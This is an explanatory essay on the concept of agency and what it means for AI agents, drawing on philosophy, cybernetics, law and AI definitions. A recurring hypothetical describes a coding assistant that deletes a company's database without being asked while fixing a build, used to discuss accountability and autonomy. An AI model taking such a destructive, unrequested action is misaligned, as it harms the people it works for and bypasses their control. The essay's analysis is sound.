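# What makes an AI system an agent, and whether an agent must have an accountable principal

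## Two meanings of "agent" and the thermostat question

An agent is something that acts, or someone who acts for another. Context usually makes clear which meaning is intended, but it helps less with software. Companies now sell language models as "AI agents" that book travel, write code and answer customers, and both meanings seem to apply, since the programs do things and do them for somebody. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent. Some require only that it pursue a goal, while others require beliefs and reasons, something the system could lose, or a person who can answer for what it does.

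### The acting sense and the representative sense

Merriam-Webster traces "agent" to the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, by way of a Medieval Latin word that already meant both a thing capable of producing an effect and a person with authority to act for another. English had both meanings by 1600. The theologian Richard Hooker wrote in 1594 of an agent that already sees what to decide on. Christopher Marlowe, who died in 1593, has a character in *The Massacre at Paris* send for "the English agent", meaning England's representative.

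In the acting sense, an agent is anything that can act, whether or not it acts for someone else. The chlorine bleach in a detergent is a whitening agent because it changes the cloth, though it works for no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that agency in a very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", since things act on each other whenever one causes a change in another, but that philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action. *Agents*, a textbook chapter on AI, also uses the word broadly, and its examples include a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp. It then distinguishes "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and act to reach them. Whether to model something, such as a dog, as purposive depends on the application, according to the chapter.

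In the representative sense, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another. For example, an estate agent shows buyers round a house on the seller's instructions, and the proceeds of the sale go to the seller. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) sets out the narrower legal definition, in which both parties consent to the arrangement and the agent works under the other party's control.

A free agent is an agent in the acting sense, though the phrase is useful only because "agent" can also mean a representative. An athlete whose contract has expired is free because no club directs him. Older moral writers tied this freedom to blame. Jonas Hanway wrote in 1753 that Adam and Eve "became accountable, because they were free agents". Stanley Milgram, the psychologist whose volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks on an experimenter's orders, used "agentic" for almost the opposite condition.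 A person in the agentic state sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes and so no longer feels responsible. Software companies use the same adjective to praise products that can do a job without step-by-step instructions.

People have complained about the word "agent" since at least 1897, when the English judge Lord Herschell said that no word is more constantly abused (quoted in Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

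### How a thermostat works, and why it is the hard case

A thermostat keeps a room near a temperature somebody has chosen, called the setpoint, by switching a heater on and off. It compares a sensor's reading of the air temperature with the setpoint, and a switch opens or closes the heater's circuit. IEEE's *Thermostats* describes a margin around the setpoint, called the dead band, inside which the thermostat leaves the heater as it is. If the setpoint is 20°C and the margin is half a degree either way, the heater comes on when the room cools to 19.5°C and goes off when it warms to 20.5°C. Without the margin, the switch would flick back and forth around 20°C.

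Engineers call this negative feedback. The heater warms the room, which raises the next temperature reading and shrinks the error that turned the heater on. A timer that ran the heater from six to eight every morning would have no such loop, so it would heat the room even if the room was already at 25°C.

In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge says that one can view any control system as an agent and offers the thermostat as a "simple (and overused)" example. Its whole decision procedure is to turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. Turning on the heating can fail to warm the room, since an open door may keep it cold however long the heater runs. Wooldridge admits, though, that we are not used to thinking of thermostats as agents.

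The thermostat is a common example because there seem to be good reasons both to call it an agent and not to. It is goal-directed in the sense that its behaviour tends to bring about a particular temperature and adjusts when something disturbs the room, and it works for somebody. Yet it consists of two rules and a target temperature set by a person. Anyone who defines "agent" must therefore either include the thermostat and explain why that isn't absurd, or exclude it and say what it lacks.

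No clear level of complexity separates agents from simple thermostats, though complexity is the obvious candidate for the difference. IEEE notes that some thermostats use model-predictive control, in which the controller forecasts how the building will respond before it picks a setting. Such a device has, in a thin sense, a model of its world and a plan. Anyone who calls it an agent but denies that a two-rule thermostat is one has to specify how much forecasting an agent must do.

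### How computer science took up the word

By the early 1990s computer scientists were building many "agents" without agreeing on what an agent was. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed the field in *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*. Their section *What is an Agent?* (1994) reports the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that this question embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses everyone else in AI. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the disagreement had to be fatal, since people can build useful systems without agreeing on definitions. But they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, which people would misuse until it confused researchers.

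Most students of AI learn the definition of an agent from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A human senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program receives and outputs strings of bits.

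A thermostat easily meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. So does a clock, which they discuss as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing but still moves its hands correctly. Their standard of success, the performance measure, comes from outside observers, and they add in a footnote that the agent need not represent its goals internally. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else.

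*Introduction to Intelligent Agents* (Gini, 2019), a set of lecture notes, points out that every program is an agent if its environment is whatever provides input and receives output. This is little problem for Russell and Norvig, who never claimed to separate agents from non-agents. But it is a problem for anyone who uses their definition to prove that a product is an agent, because the same definition would make a pocket calculator an agent.

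Russell and Norvig's later wording adds expectations for computer agents. An agent in general is still "just something that acts", as Kolt quotes it, but people expect computer agents to operate autonomously, persist over time, adapt to change, and "create and pursue goals". Definitions differ on whose goals these are. In Wooldridge's chapter, the agent acts to meet its "design objectives", which come from a designer. Franklin and Graesser, two other researchers of the 1990s whom Kolt cites, described a system pursuing "its own agenda". Computer scientists never settled the question, and for a long time it mattered little.

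Language models made the question practical. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025), a programmer and long-time sceptic about the word, describes gathering 211 definitions from Twitter users and having a language model sort them into 13 groups. He settled on a definition that roughly matches current engineering use of "AI agent": "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, offers it tools for tasks such as running a command or searching the web. The model writes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses the result to choose its next request. The loop ends when it meets a stopping condition.

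It is the thermostat's loop with a language model in place of the two rules. Each tool's output serves as the sensor, and the request for a tool serves as the switch. In a comment on the September 2025 blog post *What makes an AI system an agent?*, a reader recalled adding a feature to a stock-control program, decades earlier, that reordered goods whenever a shop's supply fell below a level the manager had set, and asked whether that was an AI agent. Mark Liberman, a linguist, replied that systems which are "agentic" in that sense are about as old as computers. Willison's definition would exclude the stock program only because it contains no language model. Engineers can use his definition to understand what their colleagues are building, but it doesn't settle the older question of whether a thermostat is an agent.

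Willison considered adding that the goal must be "set by a user", but decided against it. In products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, one model already sets goals for others, called sub-agents. That is a good reason to leave the phrase out of an engineering definition, but a weaker reason to think that agents need no person behind them, because a person still typed the original request. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers a description that Willison finds unhelpful: "AI systems that can do work for you independently". It combines both meanings of "agent", with "for you" reflecting the representative sense and "independently" the acting sense.

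### Principal, stake and accountability

Willison objects more sharply to people who picture AI agents as replacement staff. He argues that human employees can take responsibility for what they do, and that it makes no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan. He cites a 1979 IBM training slide: "A computer can never be held accountable." The slide's conclusion is that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. To assess an argument like this, we need to separate a few ideas that usually appear together.

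A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf, and under whose control, an agent acts. Both conditions are necessary. A neighbour who mends a householder's fence unasked acts on the householder's behalf but not under the householder's control, so the householder is not his principal.

A stake is something a party can itself gain or lose depending on how an action turns out. The estate agent's stake in the sale is her commission, her reputation and perhaps a licence. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom at stake, so the threat of liability cannot deter them.

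A party is accountable for an act if others can demand that it explain the act, repair the harm and bear sanctions. A party can have a stake without being accountable. A toddler beside a hot stove has a lot to lose, but no one holds her accountable. It is harder to see how a party with no stake could be accountable, at least where sanctions are concerned, because a fine is no punishment for a party that owns and wants nothing.

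So someone who says that a real agent must be accountable may mean that the system itself must have a stake and be accountable, or that it must act for a person or organisation that has a stake and is accountable. The estate agent meets both requirements, which is why the difference rarely comes up among people. An AI agent with nothing to lose fails the first, but it can still meet the second if it works for a company that a court can hold liable.

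To find out whether a system has a stake, one has to ask what it is, how it works, and whether anything could count as harming it. Examining the machine would not settle whether it has an accountable principal; for that, one looks at contracts, account records and who holds the passwords. A program could lose its accountable principal when the firm that ran it dissolved, even if its code stayed the same.

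An agent in the representative sense needs a principal almost by definition, because representing means acting for someone. For agents in the acting sense, the requirement needs an argument, because a free agent acts for no one else and is still an agent, unless she counts as her own principal. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against confusing computer science's use of the term with the law's. In computer science, they write, agents are tools that extend what people can do, whereas legal agency extends the principal's legal personality.

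### Three cases

The disagreements are easiest to follow on particular cases. Three will do.

A householder sets a thermostat to 20°C. She pays for the gas and can change the setting whenever she likes. The thermostat has not agreed to anything and seems to have nothing to lose.

A developer tells a coding assistant to fix a failing build, the automated process that assembles and tests her company's software. The assistant is an AI agent in Willison's sense. It reads the error log, edits a file, runs the build again, finds an error that mentions the database, and issues a command that deletes the database, destroying the company's records. No one had requested or forbidden the deletion. Any difficulty in deciding who must answer for the loss comes from having too many candidates: the developer who gave the instruction, the company as deployer (the organisation that put the system to use and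 gave it the power to delete things), and the firm that built the assistant.

The third case has the opposite problem. A program built on a language model wakes on a timer, reads notes saved by its earlier runs, and writes its own next prompt. It earns small sums online and pays for its own hosting. It has no identifiable operator, which makes the case hard, since people already run language models with timers and saved notes. Somebody presumably started the program, so it may have a principal whom nobody can find, or it may have none. It easily meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, and it meets Willison's if each run has a goal and an end. In the representative sense of "agent", there is no identifiable person for it to represent. If the money runs out, the program stops, and accounts of agency disagree about whether that would be a loss to the program itself.

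## The view that pursuing a goal is enough

On the least demanding of the four views, an agent is any system that pursues a goal. A thermostat is therefore a real agent, though about the simplest kind possible. People who hold this view can define an agent without first settling what a mind is. They observe what a thing does when its circumstances change, whether it is a machine, an amoeba or a person. Much of the case for the view goes back to a paper from the Second World War.

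### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted to make purpose a respectable idea in science again. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device for anti-aircraft gunners, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. It used tracking data to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

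The three men studied how an object changed its surroundings and how outside events changed the object, and they deliberately ignored its internal structure. They called behaviour active when the object supplies the energy for it, and passive when the energy comes from elsewhere, as it does for a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is also "teleological", an old philosophical word for having an end in view, if negative feedback controls it. With such feedback, the object adjusts what it does next according to its remaining distance from the goal.

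"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is slightly inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may require it, but then gives an example that seems to lack it, a frog striking at a fly too fast for any nerve signal to correct the movement. The paper probably means that the frog needs some signal from the fly before it strikes, and that only correction during the movement makes behaviour teleological.

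Some machines fail the 1943 test. A roulette wheel is useful because it has no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands don't move towards a final condition. A gun can hit a target or fire at random, so the goal belongs to whoever holds it. A target-seeking torpedo passes because its own behaviour shows a goal. The test is therefore stricter than Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, which includes clocks.

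A thermostat belongs in the paper's teleological class, because the gap between the room's temperature and the setpoint switches the heater. The paper doesn't mention thermostats, though the philosopher R. B. Perry had used one to discuss nearly the same idea in 1917. But a thermostat on its own supplies no heat. It only controls energy that stays outside it, which is how Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a soaring bird, their example of passive behaviour. To count as purposeful, the system has to include the heater and its fuel. A similar choice comes up with AI agents, where the system could be the language model alone or the model together with its harness.

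Rosenblueth and colleagues also compared faulty machines to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Suppose a machine chasing a moving light overshoots. The error now points the other way and is larger, so the machine overcorrects, and its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Similarly, when a patient with cerebellar disease lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

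If the same fault produces the same failure in a person and a machine, that is some reason to think the same kind of process was running in both. But this is only an analogy, offered without measurements. It addresses how the patient's hand reaches the mouth but doesn't explain why the patient wanted a drink, which tends to matter more to critics of this view.

On the paper's account, an agent also doesn't need to forecast, because behaviour can be purposeful without prediction. An amoeba predicts nothing and follows whatever attracts it, and its behaviour is still purposeful. Other purposeful behaviour does involve prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target must forecast the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that people might differ from other mammals partly in managing higher orders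 of prediction than these. A thermostat that forecasts how the building will respond is predicting, as the cat does, but a thermostat has a goal even without that ability.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he objected that one can redescribe almost any process as purposeful by treating wherever it ends up as its goal. Part of the problem is the wording. In his footnotes, Taylor observes that a perfectly still object counts as "behaving" under the 1943 definition if things move around it, and that two things are "correlated", in the ordinary sense, if they stand in some mutual relation. If a goal is just a final state in which an object has a definite relation to something else, then a firework that supplies its own energy, burns out and lands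 on a lawn has achieved its goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In an example quoted in *The Things We Do*, they describe a car chasing a man and ask what difference it makes whether a driver or a mechanism is steering. Either way, the car turns when the man turns. If that is how an onlooker knows that the driver has a purpose, it is hard to see why the same evidence should not count when a mechanism is steering.

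This is a good reply to anyone who reserves purpose for people on principle. It does less to answer Taylor's more damaging point, which was about how an observer should identify the goal. The car example suggests that an observer could do this by changing the situation and watching the response. If the man jumps to the left, the car swerves left, but if the lawn were moved, the firework would not follow it. Feedback therefore distinguishes the car from the firework, although both "may be interpreted as directed to a goal".

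A star is harder to exclude. It supplies its own energy and keeps its core near a steady temperature. When the core heats up, fusion speeds up, and the extra pressure makes the core expand and cool. This negative feedback corrects disturbances much as a heating system does. Unlike a thermostat, a star has no part that compares a reading with a setpoint, but Rosenblueth and colleagues cannot use this difference to exclude stars because they chose to ignore internal structure. Someone who holds that pursuing a goal is enough must either accept stars as agents or consider internal structure. Later researchers have tried to improve on this approach with mathematical measures of goal-directedness.

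Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though he used both words broadly. The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that cybernetics, the science of feedback that grew out of the 1943 paper, left out need. He argued that a feedback device has no reason of its own to care whether it succeeds. The next people to defend the thermostat argued that it has some beliefs and desires.

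### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that one may ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. He wrote that such an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person. He treated its usefulness as a separate question, which depends on whether it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

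McCarthy's thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. He writes belief as a predicate, *B(s, p)*, which is true when the machine in state *s* counts as believing the sentence *p*. Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C switches the heat on at 19°C and off at 21°C. In the state it enters at 19°C, *B* is true of "the room is too cold" and false of the other two sentences. McCarthy ascribes nothing further to it. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes anything. The sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the person describing the thermostat, and the thermostat does not understand the concept "too cold".

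To avoid ascribing beliefs to everything, McCarthy adds a second definition, which judges the whole predicate *B*. He writes *β(W, M, B)* to mean that *B* is a good account of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. In a good account, the machine's beliefs change sensibly as its state changes and are as consistent as possible. New beliefs should come from observation or follow from old ones. If the account includes goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. If two accounts explain the same behaviour, McCarthy prefers the one that ascribes fewer beliefs.

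One could say that a stone wants to lie exactly where it is and believes that it is already there, but the stone does nothing that needs explaining, so the most economical account gives it no beliefs. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have used this argument against Taylor, because it may be possible to redescribe a process as purposeful without learning anything. McCarthy adds that complexity is not the main consideration. He finds it hard to say what a car believes, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

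He admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat, and that he defends them "partly as a provocation", but he does find some modest uses for them. Thermostats measure temperature with many different mechanisms, but the same three beliefs describe them all. The vocabulary also helped when the upstairs of his house became too hot. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold up there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Words like "believed", "tried" and "couldn't" let a householder quickly distinguish a bad reading from a failed action without knowing the wiring.

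Describing a machine this way helps more when people know less about it, or when knowing everything doesn't help. McCarthy points out that someone with the complete listing of a program may still be unable to observe its state at a given moment, and that a simulation of the program in its environment might run a billion times too slowly. This applies to the coding assistant that deletes its company's database. The developer can suppose that it took the database to be the cause of the failing build. She can test this by correcting the misleading error message, running the assistant on a copy, and seeing whether it leaves the database alone. She could not get that prediction by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. Success would show that the description was useful, but not whether the assistant understood what a database was.

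McCarthy seems to have known that the plain thermostat was an unconvincing example. In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he planned to make the thermostat more elaborate until it became hard to describe what is known about it without mental terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already made an argument of this kind.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a thermostat works out how its metal strip will bend. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thermostat works as its makers intended, and can predict that it will switch on the heater at 19°C without knowing what is inside the case. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thermostat as having beliefs and desires and acting on them rationally, and predicts that it will turn on the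 heat because it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder.

People use the intentional stance on each other all the time, and it works very well. If a man says on the telephone that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, his wife can predict that a car will arrive with two people in it. A physicist who could calculate the movement of every particle would need an enormous computation to make the same prediction. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett concludes that to have beliefs just is to be a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great variety. He does not think that everything has beliefs. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is there correctly predicts that it will stay put, but anybody could have predicted that without mentioning the lectern's beliefs.

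The thermostat is near the bottom of the range. Dennett points out that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or control a train if it were connected to a speedometer and a throttle. So nothing inside the thermostat makes its state a belief about temperature rather than about water or speed.

Dennett then improves the device step by step. He gives it a second way of detecting the temperature, such as a camera that can spot people shivering, information about its location, so it can infer that the weather is probably cold, and other ways to respond to the cold, such as ordering fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and there are fewer ways to interpret its states. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and people will say without hesitation that the device has beliefs about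 the heat in this particular room. Dennett finds no step at which it goes from merely seeming to represent the world to really representing it. Further additions would lead to household robots and eventually to human beings.

This is probably the best argument for counting the thermostat as an agent. Anyone who says that a person is an agent and a thermostat isn't has to say where in the series agency begins, and every choice looks arbitrary. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't prove that the thermostat is an agent. Children become adults without crossing one, and nobody infers that babies are adults. Dennett's series does rule out a special ingredient that must arrive all at once. Someone who thinks that agency requires a rich model of the world, and that such models develop gradually, can accept every step and still deny that the two-rule thermostat is an agent.

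### Searle's objection and Dennett's answer

The philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of claims that computers think, found McCarthy's thermostat example funny. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, ending with "it's just right in here", and Searle wrote that he admired McCarthy's courage.

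Searle made the point more seriously in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats must be wrong. People can hold beliefs firmly, nervously, dogmatically or hesitantly, and Searle saw nothing like this in a thermostat. In the same paper's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers could satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that correct behaviour, even when it comes from a correct program, is not enough for understanding.

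Elsewhere he compared talking about a thermostat's beliefs to saying that a lawn is thirsty. A gardener who says this knows to water it, and nobody thinks the lawn feels thirst.

Dennett agrees that anything can be described as if it had a mind, but he has his own test for when such a description is empty, and the lectern fails it. For a complicated enough system, the intentional stance picks out a pattern that someone tracking only the particles would miss, and Dennett asks what more a belief could be. He also denies that people are as different from machines as Searle thinks. Searle holds that the thermostat's goal is derived from the householder, while a person's goals are the person's own. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett replies that natural selection shaped human goals much as an engineer shapes a machine's, so if having an outside source makes a system's goals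 derived, human goals are derived too.

No experiment on a thermostat could settle this, because Searle accepts everything the thermostat does and everything anyone could predict about it. Dennett's reply is stronger against Searle's explanation than against his starting point. Human wants may have an outside source and still differ from a setpoint in some way that matters, for instance because being cold feels like something to a person. Searle would say that a definition that leaves out whatever makes that difference no longer describes belief, while Dennett would say that what it leaves out never helped explain anything.

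Someone who only wants to define "agent" doesn't have to settle whether a thermostat has beliefs. They can concede to Searle that it has none and still point out that it pursues a goal. But this makes the word less informative, because calling the coding assistant an agent would no longer imply that it knew what it was deleting.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Recent writers on AI have mostly taken this approach, and have replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with scales. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draw four dimensions from them. They do not require an agent to have humanlike mental states. They write that a robot may find its way around a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

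Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. Autonomy (A) is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, on a scale adapted from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Efficacy (E) depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people. Goal complexity (GC) rises from a single goal pursued directly, through goals the system breaks into subgoals, to goals it generates itself. Generality (G) is the range of tasks a system can handle.

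Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use two of the scales to set minimum requirements: an agent must pursue a goal and be able to influence its environment. The thermostat meets both. They score four systems, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, with tools. The table shows their scores for those two systems alongside scores for the thermostat and the coding assistant, which come from applying the published descriptions to these cases.

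| Dimension | Thermostat | Coding assistant | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.1 | A.3 | A.3 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.3 | E.3 or E.4 | E.3 | E.1 |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.2 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 or G.3 | G.3 | G.1 |

The thermostat fits the description of A.1 because it does one automated task. That level seems low for a device that can run all winter unsupervised. The scale mixes up how many tasks a system can do with how long it can be left alone, and the thermostat scores low on breadth but very high on independence. Its goal complexity and generality are easy to score because it pursues one goal directly and can do nothing else.

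The thermostat scores surprisingly high on efficacy. It makes only a small change, but it does so in the physical world with no person in between, and the published grid gives that combination E.3. A language model that can operate a computer gets the same score, while AlphaGo, which can affect only a game of Go, gets E.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a heuristic and say that its weightings may need adjusting. They want efficacy to be a rough guide to risk, and the result makes some sense for that purpose, since a faulty thermostat can do more harm, such as freezing a house, than a faulty Go program, which can only lose games.

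The coding assistant doesn't fit the environment categories well. A company's database is neither a simulation that someone can reset nor a physical object, and no person stands between the assistant and the deletion. The rating is E.3 if the database is treated as a mediated environment, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly do for Claude, or E.4 if it is treated like the physical world because the loss may be permanent.

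The assistant's level of autonomy changed over time. Developers would normally want it to work at A.3, where a system does most tasks independently but relies on its principal for critical decisions. When it deleted the database, it made a critical decision without asking anyone, which is closer to A.4. A higher score is not necessarily better, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and its aims are reliably aligned with people's.

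Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, also proposes a scale, but only for systems that meet clear minimum requirements for being called agents. Researchers would then describe each system by how it interacts with its environment, how it learns and adapts, how autonomous it is, how complex its goals are, and how coherent it remains over time. Learning is an important addition. The two-rule thermostat behaves the same way however long it runs, so it would rank lowest on learning however well it controlled the room's temperature.

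Bent's reasons for wanting a floor are practical. Vague use of "agent" makes it harder for researchers to communicate, evaluate systems, reproduce results and write policy. Researchers can set a minimum for agents without claiming to have found the sharp line that Dennett said could not be found, just as a legislature can set a voting age without believing that people change on that birthday. Such a floor should then be judged by how well it serves the people who use it, and a safety regulator and a historian of engineering might reasonably want different ones.

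### Who does the scoring

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think it is a mistake to put agency on a scale. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology, where many scholars treat agency as something that people attribute to one another in particular situations. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn (2001): "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this account, calling a language model "increasingly agentic" describes how people have come to treat it, though it appears to state a fact about the model.

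They have some evidence that attributions vary. In one study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot later described it as having the qualities of an agent, and others did not. Some languages also mark agents in their grammar. In languages with ergative case, "the boy" takes one form in "the boy threw the rock" and another in "the boy fell". An anthropologist can therefore observe whom speakers present as the agent, and in whose company they do so. English speakers can more easily leave out who acted.

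Timaite and Castelle think that presenting a judgement as a number makes it look like a reading from an instrument, which hides who made the judgement and what they stood to gain from it. They also suspect that companies benefit from talk of increasing agency, since it can direct blame towards the model.

The four dimensions give some support to the view that agency depends partly on a system's relationships and setting. Every autonomy level from A.0 to A.4 describes what a principal dictates, supplies or oversees, so even this scale, which concerns the acting sense of "agent", measures a relationship between a system and somebody else. The efficacy scale depends on which environments matter most to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that a model's profile can change greatly when someone gives it new tools or a new setting. They do not combine the four scores into a total, so the charge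 that they treat agency as a single quantity inside the machine doesn't really fit.

The objection that agency is only attribution goes too far. Who is watching does not affect whether a heater comes on at 19°C, or whether the coding assistant tries another fix after the build fails again. People who attribute goals to these systems predict them better than people who don't, and that success must be explained at least partly by the systems themselves. The objection is stronger where the facts leave room for choice. After the deletion, the firm that built the assistant could score it at A.3 because it was supposed to ask before any critical step, while the company that lost its records could score it at A.4 because it did not ask. Both scores describe the same run of the same program, so a reader would need to know who chose each score, and for what purpose, to understand why they differ.

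## The view that an agent needs beliefs, goals and reasons of its own

A more demanding view holds that a system is an agent only if it acts because of its own representations of how things are and how they should be. Philosophers call this intentional agency. A woman is an intentional agent when she turns up the heating because she wants to be warm and thinks the dial will help. Her thermostat also seems to represent the room as cold. Anyone who denies that the thermostat is an agent has to explain why that representation isn't its own or isn't a reason.

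### Reasons as causes

The standard account of action comes from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), who both held that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who alerts a burglar by turning on a light. She meant to turn on the light and didn't know the burglar was there, but alerting him was still her action, because it was the same event as turning on the light. If she had alerted him by sneezing, that would not have been an action, because the sneeze would not have been intentional under any description.

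The coding assistant's deletion of the database can also be described as running a command, trying to fix the build, or destroying the company's records. If the assistant intended any of these, it destroyed the records, though perhaps unintentionally. If it intended none of them, it didn't act at all, and the loss just happened while the developer was using a tool.

Anscombe and Davidson also thought that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. They followed Aristotle, who compared such reasoning to a short argument with two premises, a goal and a way to reach it. For the assistant, the premises might be that the build should pass and that deleting the database would make it pass.

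Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the action. Suppose a man who takes the stairs wants exercise and also wants to avoid a neighbour who uses the lift. Both are good reasons to take the stairs, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson argued that "he took the stairs because of the neighbour" must mean that his desire to avoid the neighbour caused him to take the stairs. Some philosophers still reject this causal theory, but most accept it.

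Davidson recognized that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to get rid of the weight, and knows that he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson therefore required them to cause the action "in the right way", but there is no agreed definition of the right way.

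Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, argued in 1987 that an account based on beliefs and desires also leaves out plans. Someone who decides in March to visit Rome in June stops asking herself whether to go. She looks for flights and turns down invitations for the same week. She can change her mind, but the plan guides her until she has reason to reconsider it. A two-rule thermostat has no plans, because each reading determines what it does next. A coding assistant may write a list of steps and work through it. On Bratman's account, the list resembles a plan only if it guides what the assistant does later, for instance by making it reject a shortcut that would prevent a later step.

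The standard account is demanding. Davidson thought that only human beings had the relevant beliefs and desires, because having them requires language. The language requirement excludes dogs, and it is one of the few conditions that a language model seems to meet more easily than a dog. Many philosophers now treat the standard account as a theory of one important kind of agency and allow that simpler creatures may have another kind. *Interrogating artificial agency* notes that allowing a simpler kind also helps defenders of artificial agency, because a primitive action may need neither reasons nor a mind.

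### Dretske on what the thermostat lacks

The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that reasons are causes, but he saw a further problem, which is that a belief might cause a movement through its electrical or chemical properties while what the belief is about makes no difference. In the same way, a soprano's singing can shatter a glass through its pitch and volume, whatever words she sings.

Dretske's answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) depends on separating two questions about the thermostat. The first is why the heater came on just now. It came on because a metal strip bent and closed a circuit. The second is why a bending strip switches on a heater at all. An engineer wired the strip to the heater because its bending indicates that the room is cold. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain the wiring, but only through what the engineer knew and wanted, so the strip's job derives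 from the engineer's purposes.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the contrast with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, finds the pellets good to eat, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. No one who knew about pellets built this connection into the bird. If gravel had triggered that state instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed.

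Butlin states Dretske's requirement as three conditions. The system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings. It must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of that correlation. When all three conditions hold, Dretske calls the state a belief and the behaviour an action. The thermostat fails because it never learned anything. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails. It must have an internal state that tracks the season, but natural selection, working on earlier plants, connected that state to the colour.

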